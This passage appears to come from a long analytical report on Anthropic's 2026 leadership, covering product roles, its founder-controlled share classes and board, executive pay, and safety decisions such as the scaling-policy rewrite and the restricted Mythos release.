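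Datadog's proxy statement of 29 April 2026 is better evidence. It gives Vora's title as head of product at Anthropic since December 2025. Companies normally check these biographies with the directors concerned, and Vora had no obvious reason to leave out a promotion. She therefore seems to have received the title when she joined and kept it when her duties changed in January. Observer may have assumed that she inherited Krieger's title along with his job. Anthropic could have promoted her after April, but no announcement of a promotion had been found by December 2026.

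Published job titles from this period are often wrong. Some reports in April still called Krieger chief product officer. Cisco's *Enterprise & AI*, a page about a conference talk, describes him as both the lead of Anthropic Labs and the chief product officer. Its biography also calls him "Kevin", presumably because someone copied part of it from a biography of his Instagram co-founder, Kevin Systrom.

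"Head of product" is a less exclusive title than chief product officer. Cat Wu, who joined Anthropic in August 2024, was head of product for Claude Code and Cowork in May 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic’s Cat Wu says AI’s ‘next big thing is proactivity’* (2026). If Vora has kept her original title, Anthropic has probably had no chief product officer since Krieger left the post after 20 months.

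### The job Vora took over

Krieger had a broader job in 2024 than Vora had in 2026, as the table shows.

| Area | Mid-2024 | From January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Product management | Krieger | Vora |
| Product design | Krieger | Probably Vora |
| Product engineering | Krieger | Patil |
| Experimental products | Krieger, through Labs | Krieger and Mann |

Anthropic had put Patil in charge of product engineering in October 2025, before Vora arrived. She can decide which features Claude's users need most, but she depends on his engineers to build them. If she wanted a new feature within a month and Patil wanted the same engineers to work on preventing outages, they would have to agree or ask someone more senior to decide.

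That person would probably be Daniela Amodei. Krieger and Patil report to her, and Vora probably does too. In November 2026, Jewish News' *Meet the Jewish siblings behind Anthropic* described Amodei as managing the executive team and overseeing research, engineering, product, governance and commercial operations.

In 2024 Krieger could have settled many disputes between designers, engineers and the Labs team himself. Since January 2026 such a dispute could involve two or three executives, with a founder above them. This seems to have given Amodei more authority over product than she had when one hired manager ran most of it, though it is unclear how often she has needed to use it.

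### Labs and Ben Mann

Field reported that Labs started in mid-2024 with two members. Mann, who is credited with starting the team, was probably one of them. He was a software engineer at Google before he joined OpenAI.

Before the January change, Mann was Anthropic's product engineering lead. He had probably worked under Patil since October, when Patil took charge of engineering. His move to Labs gave recently hired managers more control over the main products. Labs now has one leader who has worked at Anthropic almost from the beginning and another who came from outside.

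Anthropic describes product development as three kinds of work. Staff first experiment with things that the latest models can only just do, then give unpolished versions to early users to find out which are useful. The product organisation then makes the successful ideas reliable enough for a large number of customers.

The first two need different habits from the third. Suppose a fault affects one user in a thousand. In a test with 5,000 people, it would affect five, and the team could apologise and fix it. Among the roughly 40 million small customers Anthropic had by autumn 2026, it would affect about 40,000. A team that has to prevent faults on that scale will be slower to try new things.

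Labs can also start work on a product before the models are good enough for it. Anthropic released at least six models in 2025, about one every two months, so a prototype that often fails in March may work well by July. Wu told TechCrunch that her team designs mainly for "staying on the exponential", by which she meant keeping up with the models' rapid improvement.

Anthropic has not said publicly what test an experiment must pass before the product organisation takes it over, or who decides. The decision matters because a product with many users needs engineers and computing capacity that Anthropic could use elsewhere. Vora, Patil and Krieger would all have good reason to want a say in it.

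### Cowork, from preview to main product

Claude Cowork shows how a product can pass through both stages. Anthropic released it on 12 January 2026, the day before it announced the new leadership. A user can give Claude an office task on a desktop computer, and Claude carries out the steps instead of only explaining them.

Anthropic called the first version a research preview, an early release that it expected to change. It described Labs on X as "the team behind Claude Code, MCP, and Cowork", according to eWeek. Patil was less specific about Cowork's origin in an interview for Forbes India's *Anthropic Claude*. He said that Anthropic wants to offer everyone the tools it uses internally for research, and that Cowork came about this way. He added that some of Anthropic's best ideas come from its finance and legal teams. Both accounts can be true if Labs turned an internal practice into a product.

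Forbes India's interviewer told Patil that the preview's launch had caused a huge market reaction, especially in India, which has a large IT services industry. Patil said he was no expert on stock markets. Still, an unfinished product from Labs could affect how investors valued other companies before Vora's organisation had done much to expand it.

By May, Wu ran Cowork as well as Claude Code. She worked with Boris Cherny, who had built Claude Code in Labs and was now its technical lead. Cherny had evidently stayed with his product after it left the experimental stage, so the two stages are less separate than Anthropic's description might suggest.

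Anthropic had combined Cowork with Claude's ordinary chat product by late September, according to *Claude Code's Next Era* (Latent.Space, 2026). Cowork had begun as a separate experiment less than nine months earlier.

This is a good result for the system Anthropic announced in January. But Labs had built the first version before Vora took over product or Krieger moved, so their main contribution must have come later. Vora probably oversaw the expansion and the merger with chat, since both are part of the work Anthropic gave her.

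### Releases during 2026

The table lists the main new products and the side of the company each probably came from. It leaves out new models, which come from Anthropic's researchers.

| Release | Date in 2026 | Purpose | Probable source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cowork | 12 January | Carrying out office tasks on a computer | Labs |
| Claude Design | 17 April | Making visual work | Labs |
| Claude Tag | June | Working with Claude as a member of a team | Unclear |
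| Cowork combined with chat | By late September | Bringing two Claude products together | Product organisation |

Karpathy, the researcher who joined Anthropic in May, described Claude Tag in a post that Haranas quoted. He said Claude "basically joins the team", so people can talk to it as they would to a person and ask for help with many kinds of work. This takes a lot of engineering, because Claude has to connect to the team's tools, remember earlier work and keep information secure.

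Claude Tag could have started as an experiment in Labs, but much of its engineering would have needed Patil's staff. Wu's group may also have been involved, since she had said in May that the next big advance would be "proactivity", with Claude learning what people work on and setting up automated tasks for them.

Anthropic also released new models throughout the year, most recently Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Announcements*. Better models matter to both sides because they can improve existing products and make new experiments possible. Neither Vora nor Krieger controls the research behind them.

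### Krieger and Figma

Krieger was also a director of Figma, which makes software for designing websites and apps. He resigned from its board on 14 April with immediate effect, according to Figma's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). The company said he had no disagreement with it over its operations, policies or practices.

Figma disclosed Krieger's resignation from its board on the day The Information reported that Anthropic was preparing design tools that could compete with Figma's main product. *Anthropic CPO leaves Figma’s board*, a TechCrunch report, noted that the two companies had worked closely together and that Figma used Anthropic's models as assistants in its software. Anthropic released Claude Design on 17 April, three days after Krieger resigned, according to *Anthropic CPO exits Figma board as AI firm enters design space* (Mishra, 2026).

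Figma gave no reason for Krieger's departure from its board, but the most likely one is a conflict of interest. Directors see a company's confidential plans and have a legal duty to act in its interests. He could hardly meet that duty while his employer was launching a rival product, especially if he was helping to build it.

Krieger's resignation from Figma's board is some evidence that Claude Design came from Labs, but a senior Anthropic employee might have had to leave the board whichever team built the product. If Labs did build it, Krieger's new job still had large commercial consequences, because his small team could put Anthropic into competition with one of its own customers.

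Vora has kept her seat on Datadog's board. The board judged her independent of the company, and stockholders re-elected her on 15 June for a term that runs until 2029 (Datadog, 2026).

### Promotion, demotion or a return to building

Krieger's move to Labs was a step down by the usual measures, though Observer called it a promotion. He gave up an organisation of several hundred people, and his new title was "member of technical staff". He still reported to the president, but he no longer decided what most of Claude's users would get.

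Anthropic presented the change as a chance for him to build. Daniela Amodei said that Labs gave the company "room to break the mold and explore". A company would be unlikely to announce that it had demoted a well-known executive, so these statements alone are not strong evidence that the move wasn't a demotion.

Krieger says he went to Amodei in autumn 2025 wanting to leave, which makes a forced demotion less likely. Vora arrived as head of product that December, while he was still chief product officer. Anthropic had probably started planning for his successor by then. Labs let him do much of what he would have done at a start-up without leaving Anthropic.

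Anthropic may also have wanted a different kind of manager. It had roughly 2,300 employees at the end of 2025, more than twice as many as some months earlier, and Vora had spent much longer than Krieger managing at a very large company. This does not mean Amodei was dissatisfied with Krieger, and it would have been odd for her to give him Labs if she was.

Div Garg, who runs the AI company AGI, Inc., told Observer that Krieger "knows how to build products that stick". He argued that the main difficulty for AI companies was now turning their models into products that people would repeatedly use and pay for, rather than the quality of the models. If he is right, Labs was one of the most important places Anthropic could have put Krieger. But Garg was commenting from outside Anthropic, and his description fits Instagram much better than the short-lived Artifact.

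Krieger's move is best described as a return to building. He gave up formal authority, apparently by choice, and kept direct access to a founder. He may still have considerable influence over Anthropic's products, since Claude Code began as one engineer's prototype in Labs and later changed what much of the company worked on.

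## What the 2026 share listing disclosed about who controls the company

Rahul Patil, the hired chief technology officer, and Sam McCandlish, the founder he replaced, both report to Daniela Amodei. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, McCandlish, but not Patil, received one of seven votes over a special share that outweighs all other shares combined.

Patil gets his authority from Amodei, who can change his duties. She gets hers from the board of directors, which appoints a company's most senior officers. The board answers to those who elect it, and Anthropic identified them in its prospectus.

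### Five classes of shares

In most companies, people who own more of the business have more votes. Anthropic has separated ownership from voting power by creating five classes of shares, an arrangement it calls "novel".

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, founders, executives and others | One per share | Yes |
| F | The founders' company, which has a single share | 50.1% of the total on most matters | No |
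| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which also has a single share | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few matters only | No |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The seven founders are the only members of their company, Founder LLC. Each has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and the majority decides, so any four of them can direct it, as Protos pointed out. If an investor proposed that Anthropic publish more about its largest customers, and every outside shareholder agreed, four founders could still defeat the proposal by having Founder LLC cast its 50.1% of the vote against it.

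The founders also vote their own Class A shares as they like. These give each of them about 1.6% of the total vote, according to Financial Express, or roughly 11% for all seven. When they agree, they control about 61% of the vote.

The Class F share always carries 50.1% of the votes, however many new shares Anthropic issues, so the founders can sell part of their holdings without losing control. At many other technology companies, founders hold shares with ten or more votes each and lose influence as they sell them. *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times on a draft of the prospectus, contrasted Anthropic's arrangement with that of SpaceX, where the listing concentrated power in Elon Musk. At Anthropic, the other five founders could outvote Dario Amodei and his sister, although she manages at least some of them.

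The Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and the Class F and Class A shareholders together elect the other three. The Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explained, but a majority of the board normally can. On paper, the Trust's four directors could therefore remove Dario Amodei even if all seven founders objected.

The founders can overrule the Trust if employees support them, according to Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely. He expects them to run Anthropic indefinitely through the Class F share. The Trust probably has more power to restrain the founders than to run the company against their united opposition, particularly if staff sympathise with them.

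The hired executives could have a little influence through the employees' votes. Rao, Patil, Smith and Vora are employees but not founders, so they should be eligible for Class E shares. Press accounts do not explain how Anthropic divides the Class E votes, but if everyone has an equal say, each executive has one vote among several thousand.

### When founder control ends

The founders' voting power can end. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, a 450-day transition begins if fewer than three founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 consecutive days. Anthropic then redeems the Class F and Class E shares without payment.

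The whole process takes about 18 months. If a fifth founder left on 1 January 2035, two would remain. The transition would begin around 1 April, and founder control would end in late June 2036.

A founder can lose membership by leaving Anthropic, dying or selling too many shares, or be removed for "cause" under the company's rules. Control would become more concentrated as members left. With seven members, it takes four to direct the Class F share, but with three, two could direct it and outvote every other shareholder while owning a small part of the business.

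It is less certain whether anyone else could join. The Straits Times reported that the draft's rule applies when two or fewer founders "or their successors" remain. A hired executive could conceivably become a successor, which would be a real transfer of control. But no published account explains how the founders would choose a successor, and nothing suggests that they have considered a hired executive.

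Public shareholders would gain votes only gradually after the Class F share disappeared. The board would divide into three groups of similar size, with directors serving three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Investors who disliked Anthropic's strategy could not replace all of their directors at one annual meeting. Companies once commonly used this system to discourage hostile takeovers, but most large American companies now elect every director each year.

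The Trust would still elect most of the board. Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. He is not entirely reassured, because he regards it as a body for good governance rather than AI safety. The hired executives' formal position would barely change, except that they would lose their Class E votes.

### The board

The founders hired executives to run departments, but people with business experience have also joined the board. Unlike Rao or Patil, they can vote on who leads the company.

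| Director | Main experience | Role on the board |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Daniela Amodei | President and founder of Anthropic | Chairs the board, sits on the nominating committee |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive and founder of Anthropic | Director |
| Yasmin Razavi | General partner at the investment firm Spark Capital | Director |
| Jay Kreps | Chief executive and co-founder of the data company Confluent | Director, as of May 2026 |
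| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | Lead independent director |
| Chris Liddell | Former chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors | Safety and risk committee |
| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of the drug company Novartis | Chairs the compensation committee, sits on the safety and risk committee |

Kreps's position is the least certain. The Information included him in an organisation chart last updated on 18 May 2026, but Financial Express's table of insiders' shareholdings at the listing has the other six directors and not him. The September draft had one unnamed seat, so he may have left by then, or the newspaper may have omitted him.

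Liddell was also chief financial officer of International Paper and deputy chief of staff in Donald Trump's first White House. When he joined in February 2026, Daniela Amodei said his judgement and experience were "exactly what we seek on our board", Anthropic reported. The Trust appointed Narasimhan that April, according to Anthropic. He has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines. That experience is useful for a director of Anthropic because a company must prove a drug is safe before it can earn any money from it.

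The safety and risk committee consists of Narasimhan and Liddell, neither of whom is an AI researcher. The founders and their staff know far more about the models, so the committee must rely on them for technical information. But both men have led or financed very large organisations and would probably notice if managers were rushing a decision. Business people at Anthropic may also argue for safety, and founders for revenue.

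Narasimhan's other committee oversees executive pay, including the founders' and Rao's. Independent directors fill that committee and the audit committee. Nasdaq normally expects a company's nominating committee to be independent too, but Anthropic is exempt because it counts as a "controlled company". It used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee, which gives her some influence over who joins the board that supervises her.

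None of the hired executives has a board seat, which is ordinary because the chief executive is often the only manager on an American company's board. It is less common for the president to sit on the board too and chair it. Anthropic gave its second management seat to a founder who runs the business side, so Rao, Smith, Patil and Vora's own manager represents the executive team.

A person's vote on the board has little to do with the size of their shareholding. Hastings and Liddell each hold 9,410 shares through stock units, worth about $781,000 at the listing price of $83. Rao's stake is around 1,000 times as large, but he can only advise the board on a decision they help make. Hastings and Liddell may have become larger investors since, because a charitable fund Hastings established was interested in buying up to $300 million of shares and the Liddells up to $3 million.

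### Rao's stake and the founders' stakes

Rao had 9,497,900 Class A shares at the listing, according to the prospectus. That figure counts any shares he could buy within 60 days by exercising options. His original options let him buy shares at a fixed price of $1.30, so each option is worth $81.70 when the share price is $83.

| Rao's holding | Number | Value of each | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
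| Shares | 153,960 | $83.00 | $12.8 million |
| Options he holds himself | 7,843,940 | $81.70 | $640.8 million |
| Options in a trust he controls | 1,500,000 | $81.70 | $122.6 million |
| Total | 9,497,900 | | $776.2 million |

The total may be slightly too high. Anthropic gave Rao another 1,122,840 options in February 2026 at an exercise price of $17.66, and the options he could exercise probably include some of these. Even if they included all of them, his stake would still be worth about $758 million.

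Rao will own considerably more if he stays. His 14 million original options, the new options and the 1,862,140 restricted stock units he received in February would together be worth about $1.4 billion at the offer price, before tax. (A restricted stock unit is a promise of a share once the employee has worked for a certain time or met some other condition.)

Each founder held between 240 million and 245 million shares before the listing, worth about $20 billion, or around 26 times the value of the stake Rao could already sell or exercise. Each founder sold about 3.4 million shares in the offering for about $280 million, while Rao sold none.

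The founders' stakes evidently reflect having started Anthropic more than running any part of it. Their holdings are very similar, and each includes the same number of options and the same number of restricted stock units, even though their jobs are very different. Dario Amodei's total is the highest only because it includes 4.6 million shares held by charitable funds, which he has the right to vote. Olah owns about 25 times as much of the company as the chief financial officer does.

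The founders have pledged to give 80% of their Anthropic equity to charity. If they do, each will keep about $4 billion at the offer price, still five times the value of Rao's stake. They could give away the shares without losing much influence, since their control comes mostly from Founder LLC. Amodei's arrangement with the charitable funds also shows that a founder can keep the votes on shares he or she gives away.

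Rao's options carry no votes until he exercises them. His 153,960 shares give him about 0.001% of the total vote, and he would have about 0.06% if he exercised every option he could. His stake gives him a strong reason to care about Anthropic's share price but almost no power to choose its directors.

### Why the pay figures for 2025 mislead

Anthropic disclosed the 2025 pay of three executives, both Amodeis and Rao. The breakdown comes from Financial Express.

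| | Dario Amodei | Daniela Amodei | Krishna Rao |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Salary | $654,167 | $654,167 | $706,250 |
| Stock units | $9.26 million | $9.26 million | None |
| Options | $4.03 million | $4.03 million | None |
| Other | $4.01 million | $2.46 million | $14,000 |
| Total | $17.96 million | $16.41 million | $720,250 |

Dario Amodei seems to have earned 25 times as much as Rao, though Rao had the higher salary. Nearly all the difference comes from share awards and from "other" payments to the Amodeis. The other payments included $2.75 million for Dario Amodei's personal security and $1.15 million for each of the Amodeis from a share buyback.

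Under US disclosure rules, companies report an award as pay for the year they grant it, at its estimated value on the grant date. They do not count it again in later years, even if its value changes or the employee has to work for years to keep it. Rao received his 14 million options in 2024, so they are not included in his reported pay for 2025.

But Rao first earned the right to exercise his options in 2025. A quarter vested, or became exercisable, after his first year, with the rest following in monthly portions. About 5.8 million had vested by December. Anthropic's shares were worth $17.66 at the end of the year, $16.36 more than his exercise price. On paper, the options that vested in 2025 had therefore gained about $95 million, more than 130 times his reported pay.

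The 2026 figures will be very different. Rao's new stock units alone were worth about $33 million at the price Anthropic used in February, and his salary rose to $1.25 million that month. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options* reports that the Amodeis each received $915,000 a year from January and $1.38 million from July, so their salaries are now higher than Rao's.

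The severance terms Anthropic agreed in October 2026 are a better guide to how it ranks the three. If it dismisses either Amodei in certain circumstances, it will pay up to 24 months of salary, compared with 12 for Rao. All three would also receive some of their shares early. The difference in pay confirms that Rao ranks below the Amodeis, but he is the only hired executive known to have such an agreement, so he formally ranks well above the others.

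Separately, Rao's unvested options would vest early in some circumstances if another company took over Anthropic. Financial Express reported that Anthropic valued this early vesting at about $134 million at the end of 2025. Such terms are common for senior managers, who might otherwise oppose a sale if it meant losing their jobs.

### What "executive officer" means

Press accounts of the pay disclosures do not mention Krieger, Smith, Patil or Vora. "Executive officer" has a narrower meaning in US securities law than in ordinary speech, so their absence does not show that Anthropic considers them unimportant.

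The regulations define a company's executive officers as its president, any vice president in charge of a principal business unit, division or function (such as sales, administration or finance), and anyone else who makes policy for the company. The company decides who fits this description, usually with its lawyers' advice. Executive officers of a listed company must normally report their share dealings publicly, so a company has some reason to keep the group small.

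A large company has to disclose the pay of only some of its executive officers, known as "named executive officers". These are the chief executive, the chief financial officer and the three best-paid other executive officers at the end of the previous year. Smaller and newer companies may disclose less, but Anthropic did not tick the box for either category on the cover of its prospectus.

Anthropic could therefore have had up to five people in its pay table, but press accounts name three. If those accounts are complete, Anthropic most likely had only three executive officers at the end of 2025. Patil would probably have been among the five best paid if he had been eligible, because he had joined that October and chief technology officers at large companies usually receive big share awards when they start. Krieger, who was still chief product officer, and Smith would also have been strong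 candidates for the remaining place.

Smith's apparent absence is the hardest to explain, because the regulations mention sales by name. Anthropic may have reasoned that Daniela Amodei ran the commercial side and Smith carried out her policies. This would fit what is known of her role, though another company's lawyer might have classified him differently.

The pay table doesn't establish who was an executive officer at the time of the listing. Anthropic could have made Patil, Smith or Vora executive officers during 2026 without having to publish their pay for 2025. Vora had worked there for only about a month of 2025, and Krieger had left his executive post before the company filed its prospectus. Their absence from lists of shareholdings is weak evidence, since those lists need not include every executive officer.

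The legal category of executive officer does not separate founders from hired managers either. Brown, Clark, Kaplan, McCandlish and Olah are also missing from the accounts of executive pay, yet each has one of the seven votes in Founder LLC. Rao is legally an executive officer but has no vote there. The category shows who makes policy as a manager, but very little about who could replace the managers.

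### How OpenAI divided authority

In May 2025, OpenAI announced a much broader job for a hired executive. Fidji Simo, an OpenAI board member and then chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart, would become chief executive of applications. She would lead OpenAI's products and business operations and report to Sam Altman, who remained chief executive of the whole company and planned to focus more on research, computing and safety.

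Daniela Amodei had the job at Anthropic closest to Simo's new one. OpenAI hired one senior manager to sit between Altman and the business departments, while Anthropic hired several who each ran a department under a founder, with none in charge of the others.

As first announced, OpenAI's arrangement made Simo responsible for a large part of the company but did not give her control of it. She reported to Altman, who could narrow her job much as Daniela Amodei could narrow Patil's. OpenAI may have changed the arrangement since 2025.

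## Decisions in which revenue and safety pulled apart in 2026

None of the hired executives sits on Anthropic's board or takes part in the founders' special vote. They could still have influenced the company by winning arguments, particularly when a safety measure would cost money. Revenue and safety conflicted in at least four decisions in 2026: a rewrite of the safety policy in February, the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April, the transfer of engineers to security work from the summer, and Dario Amodei's call in September for the industry to slow down.

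### Who approves a powerful model

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy covers catastrophic risks, such as an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the company's experts write a Risk Report on its models every three to six months and ask colleagues to look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer then receive the report and decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether Anthropic can develop or release models as planned. Afterwards they tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust what they decided.

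Anthropic does not write a new Risk Report for every release, but it must publish a separate risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than its earlier ones. The responsible scaling officer also approves individual decisions about developing or releasing models, using the company's risk assessments.

The board and the Trust have to approve a Risk Report when the argument for going ahead depends heavily on what rivals are doing. Suppose Anthropic's next model could help a skilled team design a new pathogen, and a competitor already sold an equally dangerous model. Anthropic could argue that releasing its own would add little danger, but Dario Amodei and the responsible scaling officer could not approve that argument by themselves.

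Founders hold both offices. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, became responsible scaling officer in October 2024, and Observer still listed him as such in spring 2026. No report of a successor had appeared by December. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the chief science officer, the chief executive, the board and the Trust were among those who could veto a big advance in capabilities.

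Kaplan's safety post gives him some authority over commercial work. He reviews major contracts, including partnerships to distribute models, and checks that the company puts enough resources into carrying out the policy. If Paul Smith's sales staff promised a large customer early access to a restricted model, Kaplan could object. The policy gives the heads of sales, finance, product and engineering no comparable power to approve or block a release.

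### Dropping the promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had promised from the start to pause development and release if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability.

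Anthropic replaced this policy on 24 February 2026. The new version separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic no longer promises to meet the more demanding industry standards by itself. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments".

Part of the old promise survives, but it applies only when Anthropic is clearly ahead. If Anthropic has a model that can automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In other situations it would "strongly consider" a pause.

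The rewrite had no immediate commercial cost and removed a possible future one, since the old promise could have stopped Anthropic from releasing a model while OpenAI and Google continued to release theirs. Kaplan defended the change in Time magazine, saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* attributes that remark only to an executive. It also cites a board member who preferred flexibility to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it made the original commitments, argued for the change too. He considered specific commitments a mistake and preferred aspirational goals. None of the executives hired to run product, finance, sales or engineering is known to have defended the rewrite in public.

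Under the current rules, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic says its current governance commitments are similar to the earlier ones, so Dario Amodei and Kaplan probably proposed the February rewrite.

Anthropic argues that if a careful company stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace and the careful company could no longer do useful safety research. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before keeping it had become a serious problem.

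Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* points out that Anthropic was worth around $4 billion when it made the promise in 2023. In the month it dropped the promise, investors valued it at $380 billion. A pause would have cost the larger company far more, but the timing does not prove that investors, or Krishna Rao on their behalf, asked for the change.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic broke promises people had relied on and made it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another. He credits the company for announcing the rewrite openly and in advance. He adds that press reports attributing the rewrite to competitive pressure were oversimplified but didn't seem wrong.

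### Holding back Claude Mythos

Claude Mythos was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic decided a public release would be too dangerous. In April, under a programme called Project Glasswing, it offered a preview to more than 50 organisations, including Microsoft and Nvidia, so that they could strengthen their defences.

In an October post on X, Dario Amodei defended Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos. He wrote that the company had withheld the model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. During those four months, most customers couldn't buy Anthropic's most capable model.

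The revenue Anthropic lost by keeping Mythos off general sale is hard to estimate. Its revenue more than doubled in the second quarter of 2026 and might have grown even faster with a general release, though the company might also have struggled to find enough chips to run the model for everyone. Withholding it may have hurt the company later, when growth slowed sharply in the third quarter and OpenAI's newest model impressed customers.

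Observer calls the restricted release one of Anthropic Labs' first major decisions and reports that Mike Krieger and Ben Mann oversaw the rollout and governance of Mythos. That would make Krieger the only hired executive with a reported role in any of the four decisions. Anthropic is not known to have confirmed Observer's account, and the same article probably gave Ami Vora the wrong title. Under the safety policy, Dario Amodei and Kaplan approve releases, so Krieger more likely organised the partners' access after the founders had decided to restrict the model.

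That would still have been an important job, because early access to Mythos was valuable and someone had to choose who got it. It would also mean that Anthropic's best-known product executive hire was helping to limit a release, which is the opposite of what critics might expect from him.

### Moving engineers to security work

In the summer Anthropic paused some of its training and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Much of the burden fell on two hired executives, Rahul Patil and Vora, who had fewer people to improve the products that customers pay for.

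NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) counted 5,300 employees at the company in November. The engineers made up less than 3% of that total, but they were probably a much larger share of the company's product engineers.

Some of the work they moved to was also good for business. A bank choosing an AI supplier wants to know that the service will stay up and its data will stay private. Anthropic had struggled with outages in 2025, and customers had worried about how long it kept data from its Fable model. Fixing these problems may have helped Smith's sales staff more than another new feature would have. Better security also protects the models, which are probably the company's most valuable asset.

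Later transfers took people directly from model development. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that dozens of technical staff had moved indefinitely to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference teams. More than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were to follow from the teams that build the models. The transfers therefore affected a founder, Sam McCandlish, as well as Patil.

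Dario Amodei announced these later moves himself. Neither Patil nor Vora is known to have commented on any of the transfers, although their teams had to carry out at least some of them.

### The call to slow down

Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". According to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026), Dario Amodei responded on 12 September with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Moran quotes the essay's argument that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if developers used the time to improve alignment.

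Amodei proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies with nearly the same access as employees. He also wanted democratic governments and the industry to control the pace of development together, and the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed only to the first proposal, which costs a company little revenue. Slowing down could cost a great deal, and Amodei left that to a joint effort.

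At the share listing on 19 November he promised more broadly that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and would "not bend to either business or political pressure", Hindustan Times reported. Eleven days later he announced that the company had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It would use the time to improve alignment and protect the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that a thief would need to copy the model.

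Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that Amodei called the launch delays "costly". The company will try waiting 14 days before it uses a newly trained frontier model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

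At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in about $7.8 billion every six weeks. Most of that would continue if a new model were delayed, because customers would keep using the existing ones. If the new model would have raised revenue by a tenth, releasing it six weeks late would cost about $780 million. This is a rough illustration, but it suggests that a company with more than $130 billion in cash could easily absorb the loss.

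The shares rose about 7% when the market opened on the day of the announcement. Tech Trenches warns against reading too much into the rise, because the index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes that day and some funds had to buy the shares.

Investors had probably known about the delay for a month, since Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus of 26 October that it had postponed pre-training a new model by more than a month to improve security. It also warned that safety measures could slow its progress and reduce its revenue. Tech Trenches also objects that no outsider saw the original schedule. Meanwhile, the company released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. The delay mainly affected products that would not have gone on sale for some time.

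### Whether success changed the founders

Some critics of Anthropic think commercial pressure has changed the founders' own judgement, so that they now make the decisions a conventional executive would want. These critics could be right even if no hired manager has overruled a founder.

NDTV's *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard*, an opinion column, argues that seven people with similar beliefs and about $20 billion each at stake are a poor check on one another. Former employees told the columnist that it was hard to contradict the company's view of existential risk when talking to colleagues. The column compares Anthropic with Facebook after its 2012 listing, when Mark Zuckerberg cited the company's mission of connecting people while changing its newsfeed in ways that kept users scrolling. The comparison is useful because Zuckerberg also kept control of his company,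 and a founder with enough votes to resist investors may still come to want the same growth they do.

Employees also have a financial stake in the company, and NPR puts their combined equity at $232 billion. If that includes the seven founders' roughly $140 billion, the other employees own more than $17 million each on average. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could unite against the Trust in a dispute over whether to delay a model a couple of months for extra tests. The large payments Anthropic owes its computing suppliers would add to the pressure to release the model.

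Mowshowitz makes a related argument based on the prospectus. He found that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated alignment mostly as an ordinary problem, and played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He concluded that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did. He also identified recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, as its core business plan. By his reading, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

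That last point is hard to reconcile with Amodei's essays, since in November he asked lawmakers to limit recursive self-improvement. The Los Angeles Times reports that METR, a safety research organisation, has found that Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. Amodei could answer that he wants to slow a process that is still speeding up, but the company's plans depend on it continuing in some form.

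A prospectus is an imperfect guide to what founders believe, because lawyers help write it and investors are its main readers. But companies can be sued for misleading statements in a prospectus, so its description of the business plan deserves more weight than a speech would. Mowshowitz's conclusion that Anthropic would not slow down alone is a little too strong, since the company disclosed its training delay in the same filing, though a delay of only a month or two is a small exception.

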